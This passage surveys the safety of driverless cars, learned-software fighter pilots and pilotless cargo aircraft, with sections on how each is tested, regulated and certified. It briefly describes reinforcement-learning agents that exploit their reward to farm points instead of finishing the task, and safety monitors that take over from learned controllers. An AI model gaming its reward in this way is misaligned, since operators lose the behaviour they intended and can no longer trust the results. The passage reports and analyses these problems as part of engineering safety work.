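Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025 and stopped a year later. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026 its cars entered closed lanes eight times, and three more times on 9 November. In another case a car tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to road workers. Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere.

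On 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A separate recall that day covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Waymo did not yet have a repair for this fault. An earlier recall that year concerned flooded roads.

Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, and most of the power cut and school bus cases involved no collision either, so these incidents hardly appear in Waymo's crash rates. Those rates also leave out freeways. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are good evidence of how the cars drive there, but they could not show how the cars would respond to a line of cones on a freeway.

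### After a collision: Santa Monica and Cruise

On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica got out of a car near her school and ran into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. The Waymo stopped in its lane, and an employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

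Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That may be true of the last second, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly, because NHTSA notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. Federal investigators have not yet given their conclusions.

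An earlier, worse case had shown why it matters what a car does after a collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and followed the procedure for a minor collision, which was to pull over out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

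Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car stopped in the road can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the software had lost track of a person who had just been in front of the car. Almost any human driver would have got out to look, or at least kept the car still. When a driverless car cannot locate someone it has just hit, the safest rule is to stay still until a person has checked.

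By the next morning, Cruise's staff knew about the dragging. They played a video of the crash in meetings with regulators but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and hostility to regulators, but did not find that the staff had set out to deceive anyone.

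California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped all driverless trips, recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions, and lost its chief executive within weeks. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service that December. The car's mistake alone might have led only to a recall and a few difficult months, but regulators depend on companies to describe their own crashes and have little reason to trust one that leaves out the worst part.

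The IIHS study counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but Cruise never published enough about its mileage for a fair comparison of crash rates.

### The rules for driverless cars

The United States has no federal test that driving software must pass before a company puts it on the road. NHTSA acts mostly afterwards, by investigating defects and seeking recalls. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not their mileage. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold for minor damage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and place, and to say whether a person was driving remotely or only giving advice.

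States decide whether the cars may operate. California requires permits and can withdraw them quickly, as it did for Cruise and for freeway driving. Texas long required very little, but a law it passed in 2025 requires companies running driverless cars to get state authorisation. Police have also had trouble enforcing traffic laws when a car has no driver to fine. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers send a notice of the violation to the company instead.

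No federal standard covers remote assistance. Senator Markey's office has announced a bill that would set rules for where the staff work, what qualifications they need, how long messages may take and what companies must report. The reporting rule would probably be the most useful, because the reports could show how often the cars need help and how often the help is wrong.

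## Fighter aircraft flown by learned software

An air force has a more direct reason than a taxi company to remove the person from the vehicle, because an enemy may be trying to kill the pilot. A pilot who is shot down may die or be captured, whereas losing an uncrewed aircraft costs only money. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk therefore fits combat flying better than any other job.

Air forces also hope that uncrewed fighters will perform better. Even in a pressure suit, a pilot can bear about 9 g for only a few seconds before risking unconsciousness. Removing the pilot removes that limit, but an F-16's structure is built for roughly the same load, so engineers would need a stronger and heavier airframe to gain much. Cost is a better argument for uncrewed fighters. The US Air Force has said its first ones should cost about a quarter to a third as much as an F-35, so it could buy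 more and afford to lose some.

Militaries have three main reasons to let software fly such an aircraft instead of a person on the ground, although remote control would protect the pilot just as well. An enemy can jam the radio link. A satellite link can add a delay of a second or more, and two fighters approaching each other at a combined 1,200 mph cover 1,760 feet in one second. One person can also supervise several aircraft but can fly only one by hand.

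### Learning to dogfight in simulation

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited eight teams to write software that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. At the final of the contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot wore a virtual reality headset.

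*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) credits the software's win over the human pilot to very accurate head-on gun attacks. US training rules forbid these attacks because of the danger of collision, so the pilot had little practice against them. DeMay and colleagues, who helped to run the event, also acknowledge that the programs had "perfect state information", meaning that they always had the opponent's exact position.

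The runner-up came from Lockheed Martin, and its designers describe how it worked in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). They trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The software tries an action, the simulator returns a score called a reward, and the training process adjusts the software so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely. Nobody shows it examples of good flying. Training aims to maximise the expected value of

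*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lockheed's program acted 50 times a second with *γ* at 0.99, so a reward five seconds away counted for only 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8% of an immediate one. At 0.999 it would have counted for 78%. This one setting strongly affects how far ahead the software in effect plans.

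At each step the program received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, along with details such as its own fuel and thrust. It then commanded the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder. It combined three trained programs with a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One of the three sought a commanding position behind the opponent, and the other two took shots with different levels of aggression. Each of the three took up to a month to train.

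The simulator gave points only for holding the opponent in a narrow cone ahead, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. An untrained program flying at random almost never manages this, so it learns nothing. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for pointing at the opponent or closing in from behind, and penalties for being in the opponent's sights or flying too low, a technique called reward shaping.

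The penalty for flying low shows how a safety rule can enter the training. At a height of *h* feet, it was

4 ÷ (1 + e^((*h* − 1300)/20))

The penalty for flying low was almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and nearly 4 at 1,200 feet. A program lost the fight if it went below 1,000 feet. The penalty discouraged low flying but did not always prevent it. The first version of the full program lost 5 of 300 test fights by flying too low. The version that Lockheed entered in the final lost none this way, but a later one, trained with a similar penalty, lost three.

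### From the simulator to a real F-16

The next step was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, software from four developers flew it over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulator.

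The aircraft made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. They reprogrammed the learned software almost daily. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes them updating it overnight and flying the new version the next morning.

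One of the developers was Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems. Its own account, *Autonomy for the World*, describes one such change. Test pilots found that the software closed in too aggressively for a gun shot and suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the next flights were safer and more precise. The company also required the software to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it began with an advantage, and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive.

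In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, first defending, then attacking, and finally meeting it nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart, and a person watching would have had little chance of correcting a sudden wrong turn in time.

The trials therefore relied on several layers of protection. The training rules set a floor of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, and breaking either would end the fight. The Air Current reports that an automatic system dating from the 1990s also monitored more than 200 limits. When the aircraft neared a limit, the system disconnected the experimental software, steadied the aircraft and handed control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after such a "safety trip" you "have to almost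 take a breath", because things still look bad at first. The safety pilots could also disconnect the software themselves.

Engineers could alter the learned software freely because the old system stayed unchanged. Gray said every test had been "low risk", no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an updated version within hours.

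### What the flights established

The X-62A flights showed that learned software can control a full-size fighter close to another aircraft while following training rules. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the software broke none of those rules. Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. He does not say how many automatic trips there were, which would be a better measure of how often the software approached a limit.

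The flights did not establish that the software is a better fighter pilot than a person. DARPA and the Air Force have not published who won. The flights also do not show how reliable the software is. Twenty-one flights without a disaster show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a disaster is below about 13% per flight. Even that figure assumes the software stayed the same, when it changed almost daily. Waymo's updates raise the same problem.

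The tests also left out much of what makes combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, points out that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and had not faced jamming or uncooperative opponents. The weapons were simulated. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the aircraft is to receive a radar, which would let engineers test whether the software can find and identify an opponent on its own.

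Dogfighting is also a small part of modern air combat, which now happens mainly beyond visual range. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) found that dogfighting was nevertheless the most common task for learned software. Gray said that it was "the problem to solve" so that testing could begin. It suited that purpose because the rules are clear and mistakes show up quickly.

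In 2025 students at the US Air Force's test pilot school tested software on the X-62A at a different task, dodging simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin had trained dozens of programs in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real flight would fall within that range. At least five flew, over about half a dozen flights. Most manoeuvres were familiar to the pilots, but Aerospace America reports that once, when the aircraft needed to turn left, it banked right and pushed its nose down, so the crew floated in their seats through an outside turn. The crew took over after each attempt, or whenever the software exceeded a safety limit.

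### How learned flying goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a score, which never captures exactly what the designer wants. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards tend to encourage unintended behaviour. Suppose a program gets one point for each second it stays behind an opponent and ten for shooting it down, which ends the fight. The program could earn up to 300 points by following the opponent for five minutes, far more than it would get by shooting it down early.

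Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained software to fly a small drone of about 3 kg into the path of other drones. They made the reward bonus for an interception shrink over time so that the software would gain nothing by loitering near the target. The drone intercepted manoeuvring aircraft in real flights over the Netherlands.

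Other habits were harder to remove. Early versions moved the elevator constantly, sometimes as far as it would go. The version that flew was trained with a stricter penalty for high angles of attack, and it swung the rudder back and forth instead. Van Hamersveld and colleagues had also tried ending a training run whenever the aircraft stalled. Many runs ended that way, and the software learned to avoid stalls only after the team added a penalty that began before the stall.

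The other main weakness of learned software is its behaviour in conditions absent from training. Training fits a neural network to the situations in the simulator, and nothing constrains its output elsewhere. When one input to the drone's network went outside the range covered in training, the behaviour became unpredictable. Varying the simulator helps. Van Hamersveld and colleagues, for example, varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30%. But designers can vary only the conditions they have thought of.

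Pope and colleagues found that the same program produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about one part in a million. These differences, repeated 50 times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. Rounding the numbers during training made the results consistent again.

Such failures matter more in war than on the road because an enemy will look for them. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won most of its games against KataGo with moves that would lose to a competent amateur. An air force that found a similar weakness could use it against every aircraft running the same software.

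### A simple monitor over a complicated pilot

Engineers cannot check every output of a large neural network in advance, so they usually add a simpler program, called a monitor, that takes over from the learned software when the aircraft nears its safety limits. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The monitor is small enough to analyse, and under stated assumptions they can prove that it keeps the aircraft within those limits. Automatic ground-collision avoidance works on the same principle.

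*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer monitor that flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It contains a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now. If the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout, its present state is safe. The monitor then mixes the two sets of commands:

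command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The weight *λ* is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, so the pilot loses authority gradually.

In these flights a human pilot replaced the learned software and deliberately tried to break the limits. The monitor completed all 14 tests. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area, but the load on the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier placed a related monitor over a learned controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

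The proof applies to a simplified aircraft. Singletary and colleagues treated it as a single point, ignored wind and assumed an angle of attack of zero. The overshoots happened because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. The overshoots were harmless, but in some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the monitor was not designed to prevent. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

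It also needs a safe action to take. In a level turn at speed *v* and *n* times gravity, an aircraft's turning radius is

*v*² ÷ (*g*√(*n*² − 1))

An aircraft making a level 4 g turn at 250 metres per second has a turning radius of about 1,650 metres. If a hazard appears 1,000 metres straight ahead, the aircraft cannot turn away in time without exceeding a 4 g limit. At 9 g the radius is about 710 metres, so a harder turn could save it. Making the 4 g limit absolute rules out the only escape, but letting the monitor exceed it may injure someone aboard in a false alarm. The choice is easier for an uncrewed aircraft, where the limit protects only the structure.

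Fighters share two more problems with airliners. One is that a monitor that receives false data will intervene when it should not, as the software on Qantas Flight 72 did. The other is who flies the aircraft after the monitor intervenes. The X-62A's safety trips gave control to a pilot in the cockpit, but on an uncrewed aircraft the backup has to end the flight safely by itself or wait for someone to take over by radio.

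### Uncrewed combat aircraft in late 2026

The US Air Force calls its uncrewed fighters Collaborative Combat Aircraft because they are meant to fly alongside crewed ones. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A, also called Fury, followed in October, and the company stressed that its flight was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*).

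A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the manufacturer's president blamed a fault in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. Autopilots are normally hand-written software, so the crash is probably not evidence about flying by learned software, but it is a reminder that the conventional parts of such an aircraft can fail too.

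Two months later the Air Force ordered both types into production (Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It bought the software that runs the mission under separate contracts, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. By the end of July, Anduril had completed its first Fury built in Ohio, and General Atomics had begun building its own aircraft (Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*).

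By September the Air Force's plans had grown to at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032, as well as 500 new drones to succeed its MQ-9s (Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). A third company's aircraft, Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue, had flown by early October (Rogoway (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*). The YFQ-42A then fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

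Teamwork with crewed fighters is less advanced. The YFQ-44A has flown beside F-35s, but in September Anduril was still preparing to demonstrate true teamwork between them (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). The Air Force is therefore buying these Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) before it has shown that they can collaborate with crewed fighters. Buying early lets squadrons work out how to use the aircraft, but it also commits money before anyone knows how much supervision they need.

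Software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in practice fights beyond visual range in May and June 2025, with a safety pilot aboard. Helsing has also announced an uncrewed combat jet that it plans to fly in 2027. Turkey's uncrewed Kızılelma shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile in November 2025.

China showed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, and two months later released film of its GJ-11 stealth drone flying with crewed fighters. Chinese researchers reported in 2023 that a small drone flown by learned software had beaten a remotely piloted one in a dogfight between real aircraft. China publishes little about its purchases or accidents, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable these aircraft are.

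Press reports often call all such aircraft "AI-piloted", which hides large differences:

| Aircraft | Learned | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A in the dogfights | Manoeuvring against the opponent | Safety trips |
| Gripen E with Helsing's software | Manoeuvring, and advising the pilot when to fire | The aircraft's normal flight controls |
| Van Hamersveld's interceptor drone | Finding the target on camera; throttle and control surfaces during the attack | Estimating the target's position; flying until the attack begins |
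| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Not fully public | Probably basic flight control and the autopilot |

The last row matters most because it covers the aircraft the United States is buying in large numbers. Outsiders cannot tell how far the X-62A results apply to these aircraft without knowing which of their functions are learned.

### Human judgement over the use of force

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (updated in January 2023), requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. The directive also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and it calls for weapons to stop or request instructions if they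 cannot finish an attack as intended.

TWZ notes that the US military insists a human will always be somewhere in the loop, but expects that person's place to change. "In the loop" can mean that a pilot picks each target, or that a commander sets an area and a time and the aircraft does the rest. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the first is around level 5 and the second could be level 7 or higher.

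Supporters of the military case for giving these aircraft more freedom argue that an aircraft that needs a person's approval to fire cannot fight if an enemy jams the link, and that even when the link works, the person may have only seconds to approve. They add that an opponent that doesn't require approval would shoot first.

Critics reply that such conditions are a reason not to trust the machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Learned software does not easily meet that test. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, said in 2024 that "understandability and verification are holding us back", and that there was no civil or military process for certifying such software for flight-critical systems.

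A person who must approve the software's decisions can still miss its mistakes. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for threats and shot them down, killing a British crew of two and an American pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software. The operators could have intervened, but they had little time or independent information.

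A fighter pilot who supervises uncrewed aircraft would have a similar problem while also flying their own jet. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's volunteers missed most of the failures of a machine whose reliability stayed constant when they had other tasks. An air force could measure this by planting false targets in realistic exercises and counting how many the supervising pilots reject. If the pilots approve most of the false targets, the approval step adds little protection.

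### Do pilots trust it?

DARPA made pilots' trust in the software one of the aims of the programme behind the X-62A flights. At the University of Iowa, test pilots sat in two-seat L-29 jets and managed a wider battle while software handled the dogfight. Sensors recorded the pilots' physical responses for signs of whether they trusted the software. Researchers also compared pilots' judgements with the software's in simulators in January 2023, and planned further flights in the X-62A. DARPA describes these methods but gives no results.

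Bodily signs of trust are hard to interpret, since a pilot's heart rate may rise because of doubt, excitement or a hard turn. Where pilots look is probably more useful. This can range from never glancing up from the battle display, which shows complete trust in the software, to watching every turn, which shows hardly any. Neither extreme is right in itself, because the aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the software is. To test for it, researchers have to make the software fail in some situations and see whether the pilots notice.

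On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, flew in the front seat of the X-62A (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). He told the Associated Press afterwards that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. His going up was good evidence that he trusted the test team with his life, but one smooth flight with a safety pilot aboard is very weak evidence that the software can be trusted with weapons, because it does not test whether the software can tell a friend from an enemy.

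Pilots also want to know what the aircraft beside them will do next. Shield AI's debriefings covered whether test pilots could anticipate the software's decisions. The strange left turn in the missile tests might well have confused an enemy, but it would have surprised a human wingman a few hundred feet away just as much. Engineers could penalise unfamiliar manoeuvres in training whenever a crewed aircraft is near, but this would remove some of the unpredictability that makes the software hard to fight.

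## Crop-spraying and cargo aircraft without pilots, and how they are certified

Proponents of automation usually call crop-spraying, firefighting and remote cargo the most dangerous civil flying jobs. Removing pilots from these aircraft would protect them, but the aircraft would still fly over people who never agreed to the risk and near other pilots who may not know the aircraft are there. Manufacturers therefore have to satisfy a regulator first.

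### What already flies without a pilot

Pilotless aircraft are most established in crop-spraying. Japanese farmers have sprayed rice from small remote-controlled helicopters since the late 1980s, and according to the Chinese manufacturer DJI, about 400,000 agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. The operator usually stands at the edge of the field. The Californian company Pyka builds the Pelican, an electric aeroplane that is closer to a conventional crop-duster and follows a programmed route a few metres above the plants. It has sprayed banana plantations in Central America, and in 2023 the FAA allowed Pyka to operate it commercially in the United States.

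Kušec (2026), in *Zrakoplovi već lete bez pilota, a agrar je poligon za novu eru*, calls farming the testing ground for pilotless flight. Farming is a sensible place to start because an aircraft that crashes in a field will probably hit only crops. But these aircraft do not yet replace most of the flying that kills crop-spraying pilots. The pilotless Pelican holds about 300 litres, a tenth of what a large crop-duster carries, and many smaller drones do work that used to need a tractor or a person with a backpack sprayer. Replacing the backpack sprayer protects that worker from the chemicals but does not reduce the risk to pilots. Companies also tend to cite labour rather than danger as the reason for removing pilots. According to Sabah's *Kokpitsiz uçaklar gökyüzüne çıkıyor* (2026), they expect aircraft without cockpits to ease the pilot shortage and cut costs.

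Fire crews already use small drones to map fires and drop capsules that start controlled burns. Using automated aircraft to drop water is still mostly at the demonstration stage. In tests by the helicopter maker Sikorsky and a company called Rain, an automated Black Hawk found a small fire and dropped water on it, with safety pilots aboard. Drones can also make firefighting more dangerous. In January 2025 a hobbyist lost sight of his drone over Los Angeles, and it hit a firefighting aeroplane and made a hole in the wing. The crew landed safely, but the aeroplane could not fly for several days during the city's worst fires in decades.

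From 2011 to 2014 the US Marines used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to carry about 2,000 tonnes of supplies in Afghanistan, which kept some lorry drivers off mined roads. One of the helicopters crashed in 2013 when a tailwind destabilised it and its hanging load began to swing. Nobody was hurt, and investigators thought the operators could have prevented the crash by intervening earlier. Zipline, an American company, has used small fixed-wing drones to deliver blood and medicines in Rwanda since 2016.

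Several companies are trying to automate the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane that often carries freight to small airfields:

- Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan with nobody aboard in California in November 2023. The flight lasted about 12 minutes, and a pilot supervised it from an office some 50 miles away. The FAA had accepted the company's certification plan earlier that year. In October 2026 one of its aircraft took part in an FAA-backed cargo demonstration, as Ryan (2026), in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, reports.
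- Merlin, where Burns is chief technology officer, flew trial cargo routes in Alaska in 2023 with a safety pilot aboard. New Zealand's regulator has agreed with the company which rules its system must meet.
- Joby's Caravan crossed the United States in September 2026. Paul (2026), in *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight*, reports that the automation handled the taxiing, take-offs, bad weather and landings.

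An automated flight with a safety pilot aboard is different from one with nobody aboard, because the pilot can hide a weakness by correcting it. None of the three companies appears to have full certification yet for commercial flights with nobody aboard. Merlin's uncrewed casualty evacuation trial in Morocco (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*) was still a plan in November 2026. Its pilotless SkyCourier was a concept (Ryan, 2026, *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept*). The Egret, a cargo drone designed to carry 4,000 pounds, was being prepared for its first flight in October (Udinmwen, 2026, *World's largest cargo drone packs a 50-foot wingspan and 4,000lb payload*).

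Only the smallest of these aircraft have flown enough for their safety to be measured. Zipline's drones had flown more than 100 million miles by 2025, or some 1.7 million hours at about 60 mph, and the company says nobody has been seriously injured. With no deaths in that time, the fatal accident rate is very probably below 0.18 per 100,000 hours (3 ÷ 1.7 million), compared with 0.68 in American general aviation. But Zipline's drones carry no people, weigh about 20 kg and come down under a parachute if something fails. A loaded Caravan weighs nearly four tonnes, so Zipline's record can't be used to estimate how many people a Caravan might hurt on the ground.

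### One person supervising several aircraft

A remote pilot saves a company little money if every aircraft still needs one. Companies therefore want each person on the ground to supervise several aircraft, as delivery firms already do with small drones. Robotics researchers estimate how many are manageable from two times. If an aircraft can fly unattended for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of attention, one person can look after

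*N* ÷ *I* + 1

aircraft. With 27 minutes alone and three minutes of attention, the answer is ten.

This works only if the aircraft take turns. Each of them needs attention 10% of the time. If those moments are random, two or more of the ten will need it at once in

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

of cases. With five aircraft the figure is 8%. A Waymo car can wait for an answer at the side of the road, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Bad weather would also affect every aircraft in an area together, much as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. A safe number therefore depends on how long an aircraft can look after itself in its worst ten minutes, and the average matters much less.

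Remote pilots can have the same mode problems as pilots in cockpits. In April 2006 a US border patrol Predator B was flying over Arizona at night when the pilot's console froze, and he moved to the one beside it. A lever on that console controlled the camera's iris when a colleague was operating the camera, and the engine's fuel when a pilot was flying. The pilot skipped the checklist step of matching the two consoles' levers before switching, so the lever was still set for the camera, in a position that cut off the fuel. The engine stopped and the aircraft crashed near Nogales, without hurting anyone. The remote pilot had to work out from a screen that the engine had stopped, which a pilot on board would have heard and felt.

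### Losing the radio link

Hills, distance, interference or a broken aerial can cut the link between an aircraft and its pilot. In the United States, an aircraft that has lost its link sets its transponder to code 7400 so that controllers know nobody is commanding it. It then follows a plan the operator chose before take-off, which may be to continue to its destination, circle at an agreed point in case the link comes back, or land at another airfield.

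When a pilotless aircraft loses its control link, air traffic controllers need it to behave predictably more than cleverly, because they have to move other traffic out of its way. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link over Maryland. A software fault stopped it from turning back as planned, and it flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control from another ground station.

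A fixed plan can also go out of date. If the chosen airfield closes during the flight, an aircraft without a link cannot receive that information. Software that could assess the weather and the runway and choose an airfield itself would solve this problem, but controllers would then find it harder to know where the aircraft was going.

### Avoiding other aircraft

Pilots outside controlled airspace are supposed to keep clear of each other by looking out of the window, but they are not very good at it. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. If two aeroplanes fly head-on towards each other at 150 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by 154 metres per second, so each pilot has to see the other aircraft when it is almost two kilometres away.

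An uncrewed aircraft needs sensors to detect other aircraft. The easiest method is to receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast, but many low-flying aircraft broadcast nothing. Engineers detect those with radar, cameras or, on Zipline's drones, microphones that pick up engine noise. Daedalean, a Swiss company, makes a camera system that looks for other traffic, one of the products covered in *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026). Recognising a distant aeroplane in a picture is a task for learned software because nobody can write rules for what every aeroplane looks like against every background.

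In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would give drones right of way in some airspace over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The American crop-sprayers' association objected that its pilots cannot watch for small drones while flying just above a field. If it is right, the rules would increase the danger to crop-spraying pilots, whose deaths are one reason for building uncrewed aircraft.

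### How regulators approve conventional software

A regulator can approve a small uncrewed aircraft by restricting where it flies. Pyka's American permission is of this kind, an exemption with conditions attached. A Caravan that shares airports with other traffic has to meet much the same design standards as a crewed one, and its software then goes through these steps:

1. The company and the regulator agree which rules apply.
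2. Engineers list what could fail and how bad each failure would be, using the classes described for the 737 MAX. The class sets a development assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety.
3. Engineers write down what the software must do and divide each requirement into smaller ones, until each is precise enough to program.
4. Programmers write the code and record which requirement each part of it serves.
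5. Testers check every requirement. At level A they must also show that their tests exercised each condition in the code that can change a decision.
6. The regulator checks the records.

An inspector can trace a requirement such as "set the transponder to 7400 when the link has been silent for 30 seconds" to a few lines of code and their tests. The inspector can also trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it. If there isn't one, the company has to justify the line or remove it.

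This method is very good at showing that software meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are sensible. MCAS passed, and it did what Boeing had specified.

Reliable Robotics has said that it flies its aircraft with conventional software and does not need machine learning. It can therefore use the existing certification method, which is probably one reason its plan got as far as it did with the FAA.

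### Why a trained runway detector breaks the chain

To land by camera at an airfield without radio beams, an aircraft can use a neural network that marks the four corners of the runway in each picture. Ordinary software then uses their positions to calculate whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. Daedalean has tested landing guidance aboard an Eclipse jet, according to Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*.

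The requirement "find the runway" is clear, but engineers cannot break it into smaller requirements about pixels. Instead, they train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting perhaps five million numbers until its answers match the labels. No single number can be traced to a specific requirement. Code coverage tests also lose their value, because the network does almost the same multiplications for every picture. One photograph can exercise nearly all the code without showing whether the network would recognise a wet runway at dusk.

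*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), by researchers at the German Aerospace Centre, concludes that requirements-driven certification is unsuitable for such systems. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning also rules out relying on traditional design assurance.

### What regulators want instead

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA calls its replacement "learning assurance". This method keeps requirements for the system as a whole. For the trained part, the company has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained part works on data that was not used to train it.

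For the runway detector, the company would first define the operating conditions, which might be paved runways, daylight, at least five kilometres' visibility and the last three miles of the approach. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats these definitions as central because everything afterwards refers to them. They partly make up for the fact that nobody can trace the detector's answers to a rule, since an engineer can still check whether an answer came from conditions that the company had tested.

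The pictures then have to represent those conditions. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that companies will have to trace where their data came from, check its quality and keep the training and testing sets independent. If a company shuffles all its video frames before setting some aside for testing, the test will include frames recorded a thirtieth of a second after ones used in training. The company should instead reserve all the frames from certain airports for testing.

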